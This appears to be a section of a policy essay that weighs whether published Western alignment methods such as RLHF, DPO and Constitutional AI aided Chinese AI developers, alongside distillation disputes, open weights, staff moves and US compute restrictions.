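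At a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete, The Straits Times reports. On 23 July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amount to such theft. China has since rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

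### Open weights, code and experienced staff

Unlike a paper, an open-weight model gives a developer a network that someone else has already paid to train. DeepSeek built its principle-writing judge on Google's Gemma, and the Peking University researchers tested Safe RLHF on a model derived from Meta's Llama. Neither group had to pretrain a model first or open an account with an American company. Open weights therefore helped Chinese researchers study alignment methods, but they explain less about the flagship models, since Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek pretrain their own.

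American developers now use Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to make early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Training code specifies details that papers leave out, such as how to initialize the value model or where to cap a reward. A team that downloads a working library also gets tested default settings. The Fudan and ByteDance researchers released their PPO code partly to share such details, after finding that small choices decided whether a run succeeded. American data also helped Chinese developers. Alibaba, for example, checked its first reward model against comparisons that Anthropic had published.

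People who change employers bring knowledge that is in neither the papers nor the code. An engineer who has run RLHF at OpenAI knows which experiments failed, how to brief annotators and what a training run looks like shortly before it collapses. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, for example, came from OpenAI. But public accounts of such moves give the person's name and job, not the techniques they brought, so it is hard to say how much the moves contributed. Zhipu evidently had to find out for itself in 2023 that reward models favour long answers and that RLHF can break a model's JSON, and an experienced engineer might have saved it weeks on each problem.

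American companies have also trained Chinese researchers in China. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the institute introduced deep residual networks, a design that AI researchers around the world then adopted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives this example and adds that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety papers since 2017. Because so many papers have both American and Chinese authors, it is difficult to say which safety research is "Western".

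### Papers compared with computing power

Computing power limits Chinese developers far more visibly than access to methods does. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two American crackdowns affect different stages of development. Losing access to American models' outputs mainly hurts post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while losing access to overseas data centres hurts the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, could therefore explain the post-training gains that one might otherwise credit to RLHF, DPO and Constitutional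 AI.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, and the gap could grow to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas capacity, a person familiar with its operations said. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late, VOA reports, citing Reuters.

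These restrictions could work as a rough experiment, because the alignment papers remain public while access to chips and to Claude shrinks. If Chinese post-training keeps improving at the same pace, the published methods and the companies' own skill may have mattered more than the accusers think. If it slows sharply, training on other models' outputs probably accounted for much of the earlier improvement. The result will be hard to interpret because both restrictions are taking effect at once and reinforcement learning also needs chips.

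### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues write that working on AI safety with a rival country might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They assess four areas of research against these risks and find two less problematic. One is verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used, and the other is developing shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents. They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder, but do not advise against them.

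Alignment training is not among the four areas. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance, citing *Safe RLHF*, a paper from Peking University.

An RLHF paper is a mild case when judged by the four risks. Reading it gives nobody access to another country's systems, and it reveals little that is sensitive unless it prints dangerous prompts. The main concern is that it could improve a rival's capabilities, which depends on whether the rival already has the method. In early 2022, an American paper on RLHF could have helped Chinese developers catch up. They would learn much less from a similar paper now, because they have used RLHF for years and Western developers have adopted DeepSeek's GRPO.

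The researchers also note that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. These devices make a bomb safer without making it more powerful. RLHF separates safety from capability less cleanly, because the same training run can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request and to write better code.

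### The case that publication helped Chinese capability

The best argument for a large spillover is that developers short of chips gain the most from methods that make a model much more useful with very little computing power. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described such a method, and people preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. DPO then further reduced the computing power needed for preference training.

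Chinese developers also used these methods well beyond their original purpose. Alibaba applied DPO to mathematics and code, AIWaves applied Constitutional AI to fiction, and DeepSeek created GRPO by simplifying PPO, which had become a standard tool for language models through RLHF. On this view, Chinese developers took a general approach to training models from the papers, and R1 grew out of alignment research even though its most important rewards came from answer keys.

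The argument that the gains depended on Western alignment papers is persuasive for 2023, when teams such as Zhipu's followed OpenAI's recipe almost step by step, but weaker for later years. PPO began as a general reinforcement learning algorithm, so DeepSeek could have reached GRPO without any safety paper. The famous InstructGPT comparison also pits a model with both fine-tuning and RLHF against a model with neither, so it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning on example answers, which was already well known.

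### The case that publication mainly spread safer practice

Chinese developers could make their models more capable with more data, more chips, answer keys and distillation, among other methods, but none of these trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Without the alignment papers, the models might have been nearly as capable but considerably less likely to refuse such requests.

The experiments that measured both helpfulness and harmlessness fit this argument. PPO improved the Fudan and ByteDance model far more on English prompts about harm than on ordinary requests. Baichuan reported much less harm with little change in helpfulness, and Safe RLHF made harmful answers rare in Peking University's small model. Chinese researchers also built on the published methods in their own safety research, which they then published.

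But two of these three results come from university-led research, and a product can turn out very differently. R1 had separate harmlessness training and was still easy to jailbreak without its filter. Chinese law also requires developers to control what their chatbots produce, so they would have needed some way of training refusals anyway. If they would soon have discovered RLHF on their own, they would also have discovered how to use it to train refusals.

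The argument also depends on companies adopting safer practices once they can read about them. American developers have published their safety frameworks and their tests for dangerous capabilities as openly as they published RLHF, and these would do little to help a rival build a stronger model. Chinese companies have been much slower to copy them. They adopted the methods that improved their products or helped them satisfy a regulator, and safety frameworks have so far done neither.
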